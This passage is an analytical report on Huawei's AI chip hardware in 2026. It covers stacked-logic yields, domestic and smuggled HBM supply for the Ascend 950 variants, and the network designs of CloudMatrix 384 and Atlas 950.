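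SemiAnalysis also objects to adding up the layers' transistor densities, because other companies could do the same. AMD's MI450X accelerator has a die made on TSMC's 2 nm-class process on top of one made on a 3 nm-class process. Huawei's counting method would give this stack a density of about 460 MTr/mm², well above Huawei's target for 2031.

Huawei has not announced how many layers it will use in 2031, when its phone roadmap reaches 400 MTr/mm². The formula gives 187 MTr/mm² for the projected N+4 process, so even two full layers would reach only 374. Real stacks are less dense. The Kirin reaches 238, which is 85 per cent of the 280 that a full layer of N+3 and one of N+2 would give. At the same 85 per cent, two layers of N+4 would reach about 318 and three layers of N+3 about 393. Huawei therefore needs a third layer or a process considerably denser than N+4. According to Epoch AI, the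 roadmap rises slowly to 292 in 2030 and then jumps to 400 the next year, which would fit the arrival of a third layer.

Every layer takes another wafer and lowers the yield. Huawei's method joins whole wafers, so Huawei cannot pick out the good dies before bonding. If one die in a stack is bad, the dies bonded to it are lost too. The table uses the same illustrative 0.2 defects per cm² as before, and assumes that bonding never fails and that one defect ruins a stack.

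| Layers | Yield, 121 mm² phone die | Wafers per 1,000 working stacks | Yield, 400 mm² accelerator die | Wafers per 1,000 working stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 2.4 | 45% | 16 |
| 2 | 62% | 6.2 | 20% | 69 |
| 3 | 48% | 12 | 9% | 231 |

A two-layer accelerator die would contain twice the transistors but require more than four times as many wafers. To make a million packages a year with two such stacks each, SMIC would have to process about 11,600 wafers a month, compared with 2,600 for unstacked dies. That is possible if SemiAnalysis is right about SMIC's capacity, but it would use more than half of the national output that Nikkei's sources reported in February.

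Switching off faulty cores would raise the yield. If cores covered half of each layer and Huawei could sell every stack whose defects were all in cores, the yield for the 400 mm² die would be 45 per cent with two layers and 30 per cent with three. Actual yields would be lower, because a chip with too many faulty cores is not worth selling.

Another solution is to test the dies first and bond only the good ones to a wafer. This is slower, and the machine must align each die separately, which is difficult at a pitch of 1.5 micrometres. Sources disagree on whether China can buy the equipment. Epoch AI lists it as free of export controls, whereas B.W. Yang, a professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University quoted by techsoda, describes strict American, Dutch and Japanese controls. Sales figures are more consistent with Epoch AI's account. Besi, the leading maker of these machines, earned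 45 per cent of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year, though it also sells other equipment. Both sources agree that China can import machines for joining whole wafers, mainly from the Austrian company EV Group. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura also offer hybrid bonders.

Adding a third layer is harder because only two wafers can be bonded face to face, so the third has to attach to the back of one of them. Signals then have to pass through that wafer's silicon in TSVs, for which He Tingbo gives a pitch of just under 6 micrometres. At that pitch, only about one sixteenth as many connections fit in a given area as with the Kirin's copper pads. Making more TSVs also requires the copper-filling machines that US controls restrict.

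### Is LogicFolding new?

In *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, a TechInsights commentary, Hutcheson (2026) argues that Huawei has "simply rebranded advanced packaging as LogicFolding". He says stacked logic has been around for five decades and has made little progress because of cost and heat. He cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to support the view that little in Huawei's announcement is new. Caixin Global (2026) reports similar responses from Nvidia and TSMC, which point out that the industry has stacked chips for a decade. It also mentions Intel's Lakefield, a stacked processor that failed partly because of poor yields.

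Huawei's case depends on how finely it divides the circuit. In most stacked products, each die is a complete design, such as a cache placed on a processor. According to *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (Global Semi Research, 2026), LogicFolding can instead put neighbouring gates of one circuit in different layers. The Kirin teardown supports both sides. Bùi compares the design to AMD's 3D V-Cache, which also puts cache on a separate bonded die, but notes that Huawei's connections are much denser and that each major block extends over both dies. The general idea is old, and the first product uses it mostly for cache, but joining two dies this finely in a commercial phone is an advance in manufacturing.

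Bloomberg has reported that Qualcomm, an American phone-chip designer that competes with Huawei, will license the patents behind LogicFolding (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). The deal may mean that Qualcomm sees value in the patents, but companies also license patents to avoid lawsuits, so it does not prove that Qualcomm plans to build folded chips.

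Hutcheson considers China's design software the biggest unknown. The Kirin shows that Huawei's tools can handle a partly folded phone chip. An accelerator with logic throughout both layers would be a much harder test, because far more signals would cross the bond.

### The Ascend 990 and Nvidia's Feynman

Huawei still expects its first folded accelerator, the Ascend 990, around 2030. He Tingbo's May paper gives that date, and TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that the July revision keeps it. Huawei's September roadmap, which lists the Ascend 980 for 2029, is consistent with it. Before the 990, Huawei plans to improve the process on three more generations of phone chips.

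Nvidia will probably stack logic first. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation in 2028, reportedly with stacked dies on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class A16 process. Two A16 layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, nearly four times as many as a single-layer Ascend 970 on N+4. This assumes Nvidia uses A16 for both layers, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia might choose an older process for one.

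A folded Ascend 990 with two full layers of N+4 would reach about 274 on the same scale, roughly half Feynman's density. Huawei would be back to the twofold disadvantage it has today with single-layer chips, and by 2030 Nvidia may already be shipping Feynman's successor.

Folding would also make it harder to supply the chip with data. In current accelerators, memory and network links connect along the edges of the compute dies. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples its area but only doubles its edge length, so arithmetic capacity grows faster than bandwidth. A second layer of logic adds arithmetic capacity without adding any edge. In the long term, He Tingbo proposes moving memory, power and optical links from the edges to the top and bottom faces of the stack, where they can grow with its area. She expects this to become the main source of improvement in Huawei's accelerators between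 2030 and 2035.

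## Domestic memory and the split of the Ascend 950

For now, Huawei has to place an accelerator's memory beside the compute dies, and export controls stop it from buying the fastest kind abroad. It therefore sells the Ascend 950's compute dies in two products. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and is meant mainly for prefill, which needs little bandwidth. The 950DT has fast memory for decode and training. Huawei has sold the 950PR since March 2026, but the 950DT needs HBM that Chinese factories were only starting to make that autumn.

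### How HBM is built

HBM is fast because it has many wires:

bandwidth = data wires × bits per second per wire ÷ 8

A stack of HBM3, the generation in Nvidia's H100, has 1,024 data wires that each carry up to 6.4 billion bits per second, for a total of 819 GB/s. LPDDR5, the low-power DRAM in phones, is just as fast per wire, but a typical package has only 64 data wires and delivers 51 GB/s.

Making a stack takes six main steps:

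1. A memory factory prints DRAM dies on a wafer. Each bit is an electric charge on a tiny capacitor, with one transistor to control access to it.
2. Etching machines cut thousands of narrow holes into every die. Other machines line the holes with insulation and fill them with copper. These TSVs carry data and power up and down the stack.
3. The factory glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds the back until the silicon is about 50 micrometres thick, and adds solder bumps where the copper comes out.
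4. It tests the dies, cuts up the wafer and keeps the dies that work.
5. A bonding machine stacks 8 or 12 DRAM dies on a base die, a logic chip that gathers the signals from all the layers and sends them across the interposer to the accelerator.
6. Resin fills the gaps between the dies, and the manufacturer tests the finished stack.

Dies this thin bend and crack easily, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates yields for eight-layer HBM3 from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. In the model, 35 per cent of the DRAM dies work and 70 per cent of the stacks survive assembly, so the overall yield is about 25 per cent.

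If each of the eight layers carries the same risk, a 70 per cent assembly yield means each layer succeeds 95.6 per cent of the time. At that rate, a twelve-layer stack would have an assembly yield of 59 per cent, and the overall yield would fall to about 20 per cent.

A wafer holds about 580 dies of 110 mm², enough for 72 eight-layer stacks. At a 25 per cent yield, 18 of those stacks work. SK Hynix, the Korean market leader, would get about 50 from the same wafer at the 70 per cent yield reported in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

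### What CXMT and XMC can make

CXMT has mastered ordinary DRAM. It began in 2016 with technology from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and by the second quarter of 2026 it had 10 per cent of worldwide DRAM revenue. HBM dies are harder to make because they are larger and have to meet stricter limits. Wang and colleagues consider die yield a major problem and stacking a bigger one. In June 2026 they thought CXMT was still struggling to make eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip it for the next generation, HBM3E.

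In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. By late October, according to Reuters, CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned limited production within two months, at yields of 20 to 30 per cent. One Reuters source said the samples performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could start in 2027.

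Much less is known about XMC, a smaller manufacturer in Wuhan. Tom's Hardware cites a 2024 Reuters report that XMC and CXMT were both developing ways to package HBM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei, without a published yield figure or teardown to base this on. A third company, JHICC, makes the older HBM2E, mostly for testing and niche uses, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026).

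HBM assembly should be easier to build up in China than DRAM production, because export controls restrict assembly less. CXMT works with the packaging company Tongfu, and the Chinese toolmakers Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason are developing machines for stacking HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

### Is HiBL really HBM?

Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT's memory HiZQ 2.0. The table compares the fastest version of each chip with the version Huawei uses in the Atlas 350 card or the Atlas 650E server.

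| | 950PR | 950PR in the Atlas 350 | 950DT | 950DT in the Atlas 650E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at FP8 (TFLOPS) | 919 | 804 | 1,034 | 804 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 112 | 144 | 96 |
| Bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Operations per byte at peak | 574 | 574 | 258 | 201 |

Xu calls both memories "proprietary HBMs" and describes HiBL as a low-cost version that is more cost-effective than HBM3E. TrendForce repeats Chinese reports that Huawei designed HiBL itself. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei has not disclosed how it makes or packages either memory.

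Epoch AI thinks HiBL is closer to LPDDR than to HBM, partly because the 950PR has the same memory capacity as the older 910C but only half the bandwidth. In a picture said to show the 950PR, the memory modules also appear to sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The timing also fits LPDDR better, since the 950PR was in mass production in early 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR.

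Huawei's specifications fit both explanations. The Atlas 350's chip has exactly seven eighths of the full 950PR's capacity and bandwidth, which suggests that the memory consists of eight equal parts of 16 GB and 200 GB/s. Four ordinary LPDDR5 packages with 64 wires each would provide 200 GB/s. An HBM stack with 1,024 wires would also provide it at a quarter of HBM3's top speed, but it would be odd to build HBM and then run it so slowly.

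Card prices also suggest that HiBL is much cheaper than HBM. In September 2026 a 950PR card cost more than 80,000 yuan and a 950DT card more than 250,000, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026), although both use the same compute dies. Scarcity could account for some of the difference. Epoch AI's explanation is more convincing, mainly because nobody has identified a factory that could have supplied so much HBM at the time. HiBL could also be a custom stacked memory that fits neither standard, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

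HiZQ is almost certainly real HBM, but its design is also unclear. According to Epoch AI, the 950DT has four stacks, so each has to deliver 1 TB/s to reach the total of 4 TB/s. With the standard 1,024 wires per stack, each wire would have to carry 7.8 billion bits per second, which is more than HBM3 allows but within HBM3E's range. If CXMT's stacks only perform like HBM3, four of them would deliver about 3.3 TB/s.

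Huawei could make up the difference with more wires. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM that departs from the industry standard. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei will present a design with twice the data-pin density of the HBM that Samsung and SK hynix mass-produce. With 2,048 wires per stack, each wire would need to carry only 3.9 billion bits per second. But a chip built for such stacks could not use smuggled Korean ones unless Huawei designed it to accept both.

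The 950DT's two capacities probably reflect the height of its memory stacks. An eight-layer HBM3E stack usually holds 24 GB and a twelve-layer stack 36 GB, so four stacks make 96 GB or 144 GB. Huawei lists the Atlas 650E with 96 GB per chip, and Epoch AI assumes the same amount for the 950DTs shipped in 2026. This makes sense if CXMT has more trouble making twelve-layer stacks. The total memory Huawei advertises for the full Atlas 950 supernode still works out to 144 GB per chip.

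### Why prefill and decode suit different memory

The operations per byte in the table are the peak speed divided by the bandwidth. The 950PR needs more than twice as much arithmetic per byte as the 950DT to reach its peak speed.

Decode with 8-bit weights involves only two operations per byte for a single user. If the chip serves a batch of B users together, it can use each weight B times before reading the next. That is 2B operations per byte, so arithmetic becomes the limit when

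B = peak speed ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

By this calculation, the 950PR needs a batch of about 287 users to reach its peak speed, and the 950DT needs about 129. With only 32 users, the 950PR would reach 11 per cent of its peak speed and the 950DT 25 per cent.

In prefill, by contrast, a chip processing a prompt of 8,000 tokens uses each weight 8,000 times and performs 16,000 operations per byte. That is far more than either version needs, so the 950PR's slower memory hardly matters.

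The formula for B leaves out several things:

- Huawei's peak speeds include the vector units, and no chip sustains its full peak speed or bandwidth.
- If the weights have 4 bits but the arithmetic runs at FP8, the chip reads half as many bytes, and the required batch is also halved.
- In a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-R1, an expert processes only one token in 32 on average. The 950DT would need a batch of about 4,100 to give every expert 129 tokens.
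- The chip also has to read each user's key-value cache, the intermediate results that a model stores for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

The cache is often the most important of these, because each user has a separate one, so a larger batch does not reduce the reading per user. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters and the layout of Meta's Llama 3 70B takes up 70 GB at 8 bits. Its cache is about 164 KB per token, or 1.3 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. The table shows the best one chip could do with that model if only memory bandwidth limits decode and the prefill figures exclude the arithmetic of the attention step.

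| | Atlas 350 (950PR, 112 GB) | 950DT (144 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read an 8,000-token prompt | 1.4 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Conversations that fit in memory | 32 | 56 |
| Time per token for each user | 80 milliseconds | 36 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second for all users | 400 | 1,560 |

Both chips run out of memory well before the batch size is large enough for arithmetic to become the limit. The 950DT is only about 30 per cent faster at prefill but almost four times as fast at decode.

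An operator can therefore use a 950PR to process the prompt, then send the cache to a 950DT to generate the answer. Sending 1.3 GB takes about 20 milliseconds over the Atlas 350's standard PCIe connection and just over 1 millisecond at the chip's full network speed. Both times are short compared with the time needed to process the prompt.

At the September prices, the 950DT costs about three times as much as the 950PR. The 950PR therefore offers about 2.4 times as much prefill per yuan, while the 950DT offers about 25 per cent more decode. That decode advantage disappears if the 950DT has only 96 GB of memory, because it then has room for only 19 of these conversations and would produce about 800 tokens per second, fewer per yuan than the 950PR. Operators can free up memory by spreading the model over several chips, but even then the two products offer similar bandwidth for the money. A stronger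 argument for the 950DT is that each user gets answers about twice as fast, from fewer chips.

The split also saves scarce HBM. Huawei reportedly planned 750,000 950PRs for 2026, and giving each of them four stacks would have taken three million stacks. Epoch AI thinks CXMT and XMC could supply enough memory that year for 240,000 950DTs, which would use about a third as many stacks.

### The foreign stockpile

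Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before the export controls took effect, according to Epoch AI. Most were 16 GB stacks of Samsung's HBM2E. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei.

By the end of 2025, Huawei had used most of the stockpiled memory stacks. Epoch AI counts about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. If 80 per cent of packages worked, those chips used about 7.6 million stacks, including those lost in failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

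The old stacks are no use for the 950DT because four of them hold only 64 GB and deliver less than half the bandwidth it needs. This is probably one reason Huawei kept making the 910C after the 950 came out.

### Smuggled memory

The US rules ban exports of separate HBM stacks to China but judge a package that contains a processor by the processor's performance. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, summarises a report by The Information on how smugglers exploit this difference. Packaging companies elsewhere in Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak for any data centre. The packages pass through Hong Kong to mainland China, where workshops remove the memory and throw away the processors. Many stacks crack or warp during removal.

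Wang and colleagues describe a similar trade in partly assembled modules, as well as re-exports through foreign offices and partner companies. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

Nobody knows how much memory arrives through smuggling. TechRadar, which Stan quotes, criticised The Information's report for relying on anonymous dealers and citing no volumes or seizures. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling could supply enough memory for 80,000 950DTs in 2026, but calls the figure highly speculative. It based the estimate on unusual revenue increases at two distributors suspected of smuggling, assuming a memory price of $15 per GB.

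Recent prices suggest that the estimate may be too high. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. For a stack of 24 or 36 GB, that is $110 to $170 per GB. Intermediaries may keep much of that price, but if the distributors also charged well above $15 per GB, the same revenue would represent far less memory. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) puts the price of a 950DT card above $37,000. Four stacks at $4,000 each would cost $16,000, more than 40 per cent of the card's price.

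### How fast domestic supply can grow

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use a growing share of its wafers for HBM. The figures for 2026 to 2028 are forecasts.

| End of year | CXMT wafers per month for HBM | All CXMT wafers per month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

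These are end-of-year rates, and Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to turn a new wafer into a finished accelerator. Even if CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month in December 2026, Huawei will not have accelerators made with that output until about May 2027. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could be using ten times as many wafers for HBM by 2030 as at the end of 2026, if it triples its total capacity and raises HBM's share to more than 30 per cent.

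CXMT has little financial reason to expand HBM production so quickly. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and the worldwide memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM very profitable. CXMT's operating margin was about 70 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, with almost no HBM sales. The prospectus for its stock market listing, which covers 29.5 billion yuan of planned investment, does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues base their forecast partly on pressure from the Chinese government.

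Huawei also has to share CXMT's HBM with other Chinese designers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share will fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028 as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba make more of their own accelerators. Cambricon's next chip has 196 GB of HBM3, according to a brokerage report cited by 观察者网, or about twice as much memory as the smaller 950DT. Wang and colleagues think Chinese designers would still choose foreign HBM if they could get it.

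The shortage is already raising prices. China Economic Review reports that Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent within two months, and that Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases. CXMT's HBM3E is unlikely to lower prices much soon, since one of Reuters' sources expects it to cost more than comparable foreign memory.

### Is the 950DT shipping in volume?

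Huawei has started delivering the 950DT, but there is no good evidence of large volumes. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the first cluster built on the chip began operating in mid-November. The project cost 1 billion yuan, which could have bought at most 4,000 cards at 250,000 yuan each.

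Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 now looks too high. CXMT was planning only limited production of HBM3E in the last weeks of the year, and wafers started then will not become accelerators until 2027. Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. The estimate could still be right if CXMT made much more HBM3 earlier in the year than anyone has reported, or if Huawei has more foreign memory than Epoch AI assumes.

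Huawei may depend even more on foreign memory for its next chip, the Ascend 960DT. According to The Information's report, as summarised by Stan, Huawei has told some customers that the chip will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. This is consistent with the planned specifications. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists 288 GB at 9.6 TB/s, which eight standard twelve-layer stacks of HBM3E would provide at 36 GB and 1.2 TB/s each. CXMT would have to improve both its yields and its memory speed to supply such stacks in quantity by the planned launch in early 2027.

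## Linking thousands of weaker chips into one machine

The largest AI models do not fit on any single chip. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes 10 TB at 8 bits per parameter, enough to fill the memory of 70 Ascend 950DTs before they store any data for users' requests. Operators therefore split such models over many chips, which must constantly exchange data. Huawei's customers need more chips than Nvidia's for the same work, so they need a fast network that connects more chips.

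Huawei builds such networks into its supernodes. CloudMatrix 384, with 384 Ascend 910Cs, has been in use since 2025. The full Atlas 950, with 8,192 Ascend 950DTs, was due in the last quarter of 2026, but so far Huawei has shown only a version one eighth that size.

### Why splitting a model creates traffic

Engineers usually combine several ways of splitting a model. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much traffic each one causes in training a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters.

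| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of the matrices in each layer | Partial results, which they add up | 52.9% |
| Sequence parallelism | A section of the text | Results that the attention step needs from other sections | 44.1% |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | Tokens on their way to an expert and back | 1.5% |
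| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and part of the training data | Gradients, at the end of each training step | 1.3% |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Results passed on to the next layers | 0.1% |

Tensor parallelism causes so much traffic because no chip has a complete result until all of them have added up their parts, and this happens in every layer. With the usual method, each of N chips has to send

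data per chip = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × size of the result

In this example the result is 360 MB, so each chip sends 630 MB if 8 chips share the work and 675 MB if 16 do. If an operator replaces 8 chips with 16 that are half as fast, the arithmetic takes as long as before, but each slower chip still sends about as much data as each faster one did. The weaker chips therefore need more links, each as fast as those between the faster chips.

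In most clusters, only the eight chips inside one server have fast links to each other. A typical 400-gigabit link between servers carries 50 GB/s, so sending 675 MB over it takes 13.5 milliseconds. An Ascend 950 can send 1,000 GB/s over all its links combined, which would cut the time to 0.7 milliseconds. Engineers therefore try to keep tensor-parallel groups within the fast part of the network.

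Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 extends the fast part of the network to a whole rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Each GPU delivers about 2.5 PFLOPS at FP16, compared with about 0.76 for Huawei's 910C, so Huawei would need to link nearly 240 chips in a fast network to match the rack's computing power.

### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's machine has 384. Xu calls the hardware the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD and CloudMatrix 384 the cloud service that runs on it, but most people use the second name for both. It fills 16 racks. Twelve of them hold 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs, four of Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs and seven switch chips, and the other four hold only switches. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, data travels between chips in different servers like this:

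1. The sending chip passes the data to one of the seven switch chips in its own server.
2. This switch forwards the data to one of 16 second-tier switch chips in the communication racks. Each of the seven has its own set of 16.
3. The second-tier chip has 48 ports, one for every server, and sends the data straight to the right one.
4. A switch chip in that server passes the data to the receiving chip.

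The wiring inside the server is copper. Copper cables can connect at most two cabinets at these speeds, as Xu explained in 2025, so the 5,376 links between the two tiers run over optical fibre.

Each server has as much bandwidth to the second tier of switches as its processors have to their own switches, so all the processors can send data to other servers at full speed at the same time. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3 per cent lower than within a server, and the extra delay is under a microsecond. Xu said the Ascend 950's bandwidth of 2 TB/s, counting both directions, is 2.5 times the 910C's. A 910C can therefore send about 400 GB/s to any of the other 383 chips.

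This equality requires 448 switch chips for 384 accelerators, with 336 in the servers and 112 in the communication racks. The design is also already at its maximum of 48 servers, because each second-tier chip has 48 ports. A larger machine would need switches with more ports or a third tier.

Programs reach only part of the peak bandwidth. The engineers measured how fast each die could send tokens to experts and collect the results. They compared these speeds with published figures for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for China, running over a 400-gigabit network.

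| Dies or GPUs taking part | Sending tokens, CloudMatrix / H800 (GB/s) | Collecting results, CloudMatrix / H800 (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71 / 46 | 131 / 46 |
| 64 | 58 / 40 | 103 / 41 |
| 256 | 54 / 39 | 103 / 40 |

With 256 processors, the H800s used about 80 per cent of their 50 GB/s links, while the Ascend dies used 27 to 52 per cent of roughly 200 GB/s each. Huawei's network was faster, but its software used a smaller share of its bandwidth. The engineers call the decline in the sending column a scalability bottleneck in their current program. The comparison also favours Huawei because the H800s were in ordinary servers rather than a 72-GPU rack.

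The network also connects the CPUs, so Huawei can pool the ordinary memory of all 48 servers. When the system starts, each server registers the memory it contributes. To find data later, a program looks up its key in an index, which gives the server and the address. The accelerator's own transfer engine then reads that address through the switches, without involving a CPU. In conventional clusters, reading another server's memory is about ten times slower than reading local memory, so schedulers try to send each user back to the server that cached their earlier conversation. With the pool, any accelerator can read that cache and continue the conversation. In one test, reusing 90 per cent of a prompt from the pool cut the wait for the first token by 59 per cent.

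The machine has two other networks. One links the accelerators to other supernodes and carries caches from prefill to decode, so these transfers don't interfere with decode traffic. The other connects the machine to storage and the rest of the data centre.

A larger supernode is also easier to fill. Many jobs need a group of chips in the same supernode, so leftover chips are useless if there are too few for the next job. In a simulation based on real requests, with groups averaging about ten chips, operators could assign more than 94 per cent of the chips in supernodes of 384 but less than 91 per cent in supernodes of 224.

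### How the Atlas 950 design reaches 8,192 chips

For 8,192 chips, a fully switched network would be very expensive. Liao and colleagues estimate that it would make up 67 per cent of the cost of the whole system. But tensor and sequence parallelism cause 97 per cent of the traffic in their example, mostly within groups of neighbouring chips. They therefore give neighbours most of the bandwidth and connect them directly, without switches:

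- On each board, every one of the eight chips has a direct link to the other seven.
- A rack has eight boards, or 64 chips. Each chip also has a direct link to the chip in the same position on every other board.
- A pod has 16 racks in a four-by-four grid, or 1,024 chips. Each rack has direct links to the three others in its row and the three others in its column.
- Eight pods make up the full machine of 8,192 chips, and large switches connect them.

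The chips can forward data for each other, so data reaches any chip in the same rack in at most two hops. Liao and colleagues estimate that this design needs 98 per cent fewer large switches and 93 per cent fewer optical modules than a fully switched one, and that the network's share of the cost falls to 20 per cent.

The drawback is that each chip has to divide its bandwidth among many links. Each chip has 72 lanes that carry 14 GB/s each, and 16 of them lead to other racks by default. If the other 56 serve the chip's 14 direct neighbours equally, each neighbour gets four lanes, or 56 GB/s. Two neighbouring chips can exchange data faster by also sending some of it through other chips, but this uses those chips' bandwidth.

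Bandwidth falls further with distance. Each chip's 16 lanes to other racks carry 224 GB/s. Each link between two racks has 128 lanes, so a rack's six direct links use 768 of the 1,024 lanes that leave it. The remaining 256 can go to the switches between pods, which gives each chip four lanes, or 56 GB/s.

The hardest case for such a network is when every chip sends equal amounts of data to every other chip. The table gives the most each chip could send in that case, calculated from these lane counts and, for Nvidia, from figures Xu gave journalists in September 2026. Xu put the NVL72's bandwidth per GPU at 1.8 TB/s inside the rack and 0.2 TB/s outside it. The first figure counts both directions, and the second presumably does too.

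| Chips exchanging data equally | GB/s each chip can send |
|---|---|
| Atlas 950 design, one rack (64) | about 440 |
| Atlas 950 design, one pod (1,024) | about 110 |
| Atlas 950 design, full machine (8,192) | about 64 |
| CloudMatrix 384 (384) | about 400 |
| Nvidia NVL72, one rack (72) | about 900 |
| Nvidia NVL72, many racks | about 100 |

The Atlas rack reaches only 440 GB/s because most pairs of chips are two hops apart, so most data uses two links. By this measure, Nvidia's rack is twice as fast as Huawei's. In larger groups, the older CloudMatrix is fastest, up to its limit of 384 chips. An 8,192-chip Atlas would be slower than many Nvidia racks connected by an ordinary network. Huawei's advertised total of 16 PB/s for the full Atlas 950 is 2 TB/s multiplied by 8,192, so it doesn't reflect any of these differences.

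Training rarely requires such even traffic. Liao and colleagues simulated training five models on 8,192 chips and found that direct links within the rack gave 93 to 96 per cent of the speed of a fully switched rack. Using direct links between racks as well reduced speed by less than a further 1 per cent. They calibrated their simulator on prototype hardware.

But the mixture-of-experts models in these tests have only 16 or 32 experts per layer, while DeepSeek-R1 has 256. Models with so many experts cause much more traffic between distant chips. Liao and colleagues propose sending one copy of a token to each distant group and duplicating it there. This should help, but they do not report a test with hundreds of experts.

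Huawei has not confirmed that the Atlas 950 follows the *UB-Mesh* design exactly. The numbers match, since the full machine has 128 compute cabinets of 64 chips each, and the version displayed in 2026 had 16 cabinets, which make up one pod in the design. The cabling seems to differ, because *UB-Mesh* uses electrical cables between neighbouring cabinets, whereas *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) describes electrical links inside the cabinets and optical switches and fibre between them.

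The bandwidth between cabinets may also be higher than in the paper, since Xu gave it as up to 800 GB/s. Counted in both directions, that is almost twice the paper's default and close to an alternative with 32 lanes per chip, which Liao and colleagues found slightly better for long texts. But 800 GB/s is also the 910C's total bandwidth, so Xu may have been describing the older machine.

### UnifiedBus

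Huawei uses one protocol, UnifiedBus, for all these links. A typical Nvidia cluster uses at least three: PCIe between CPUs and GPUs, NVLink between GPUs, and InfiniBand or Ethernet between servers or racks. Converting data between protocols takes time. Liao Heng, the chief scientist of HiSilicon and first author of *UB-Mesh*, told journalists that going from NVLink to InfiniBand takes at least a microsecond, while UnifiedBus can pass data from the inner network to the outer one in about 150 nanoseconds.

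UnifiedBus also lets a processor use another processor's memory directly. To read a number from another chip, a program issues the same kind of load instruction that it would use for local memory:

1. The chip's UnifiedBus controller works out where the data is. Network addresses have separate parts for pod, rack and board, so the controller needs only a small table to find the way.
2. Switches or other chips forward the request.
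3. The controller on the receiving chip fetches the data from memory and sends it back.

A program on one chip can read another chip's memory without a CPU authorizing the transfer or copying the data. Huawei calls this peer access to distinguish it from older designs, in which a CPU controls the accelerators. Programs can also write to another chip's memory. On CloudMatrix, the vector cores write tokens directly into the memory of the chip that holds the right expert, which avoids the transfer engine's start-up delay.

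Huawei describes a supernode as one computer, which is accurate for how programs address memory but not for how fast they get data from it, because remote memory is much slower than local memory. A 950DT reads its own HBM at 4 TB/s, but its network links together bring in only 1 TB/s. A remote request may also take 3 microseconds, during which the chip could perform about 3 billion operations at FP8. Software therefore still has to keep data close to where it is needed and request distant data in advance.

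Huawei's figures for the delay are hard to compare. In 2025 Xu claimed 2.1 microseconds between accelerators in different cabinets, compared with about 3 for existing technology, but did not say whether this was one way or a round trip. For the 1,024-chip machine of July 2026, Huawei gave a round trip of 3 microseconds, according to 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*. Light takes about 1 microsecond to travel through 200 metres of fibre, the range that Huawei advertises, so a round trip would take up nearly all of the 2.1 microseconds. Xu's figure is therefore probably for one direction or for shorter cables.

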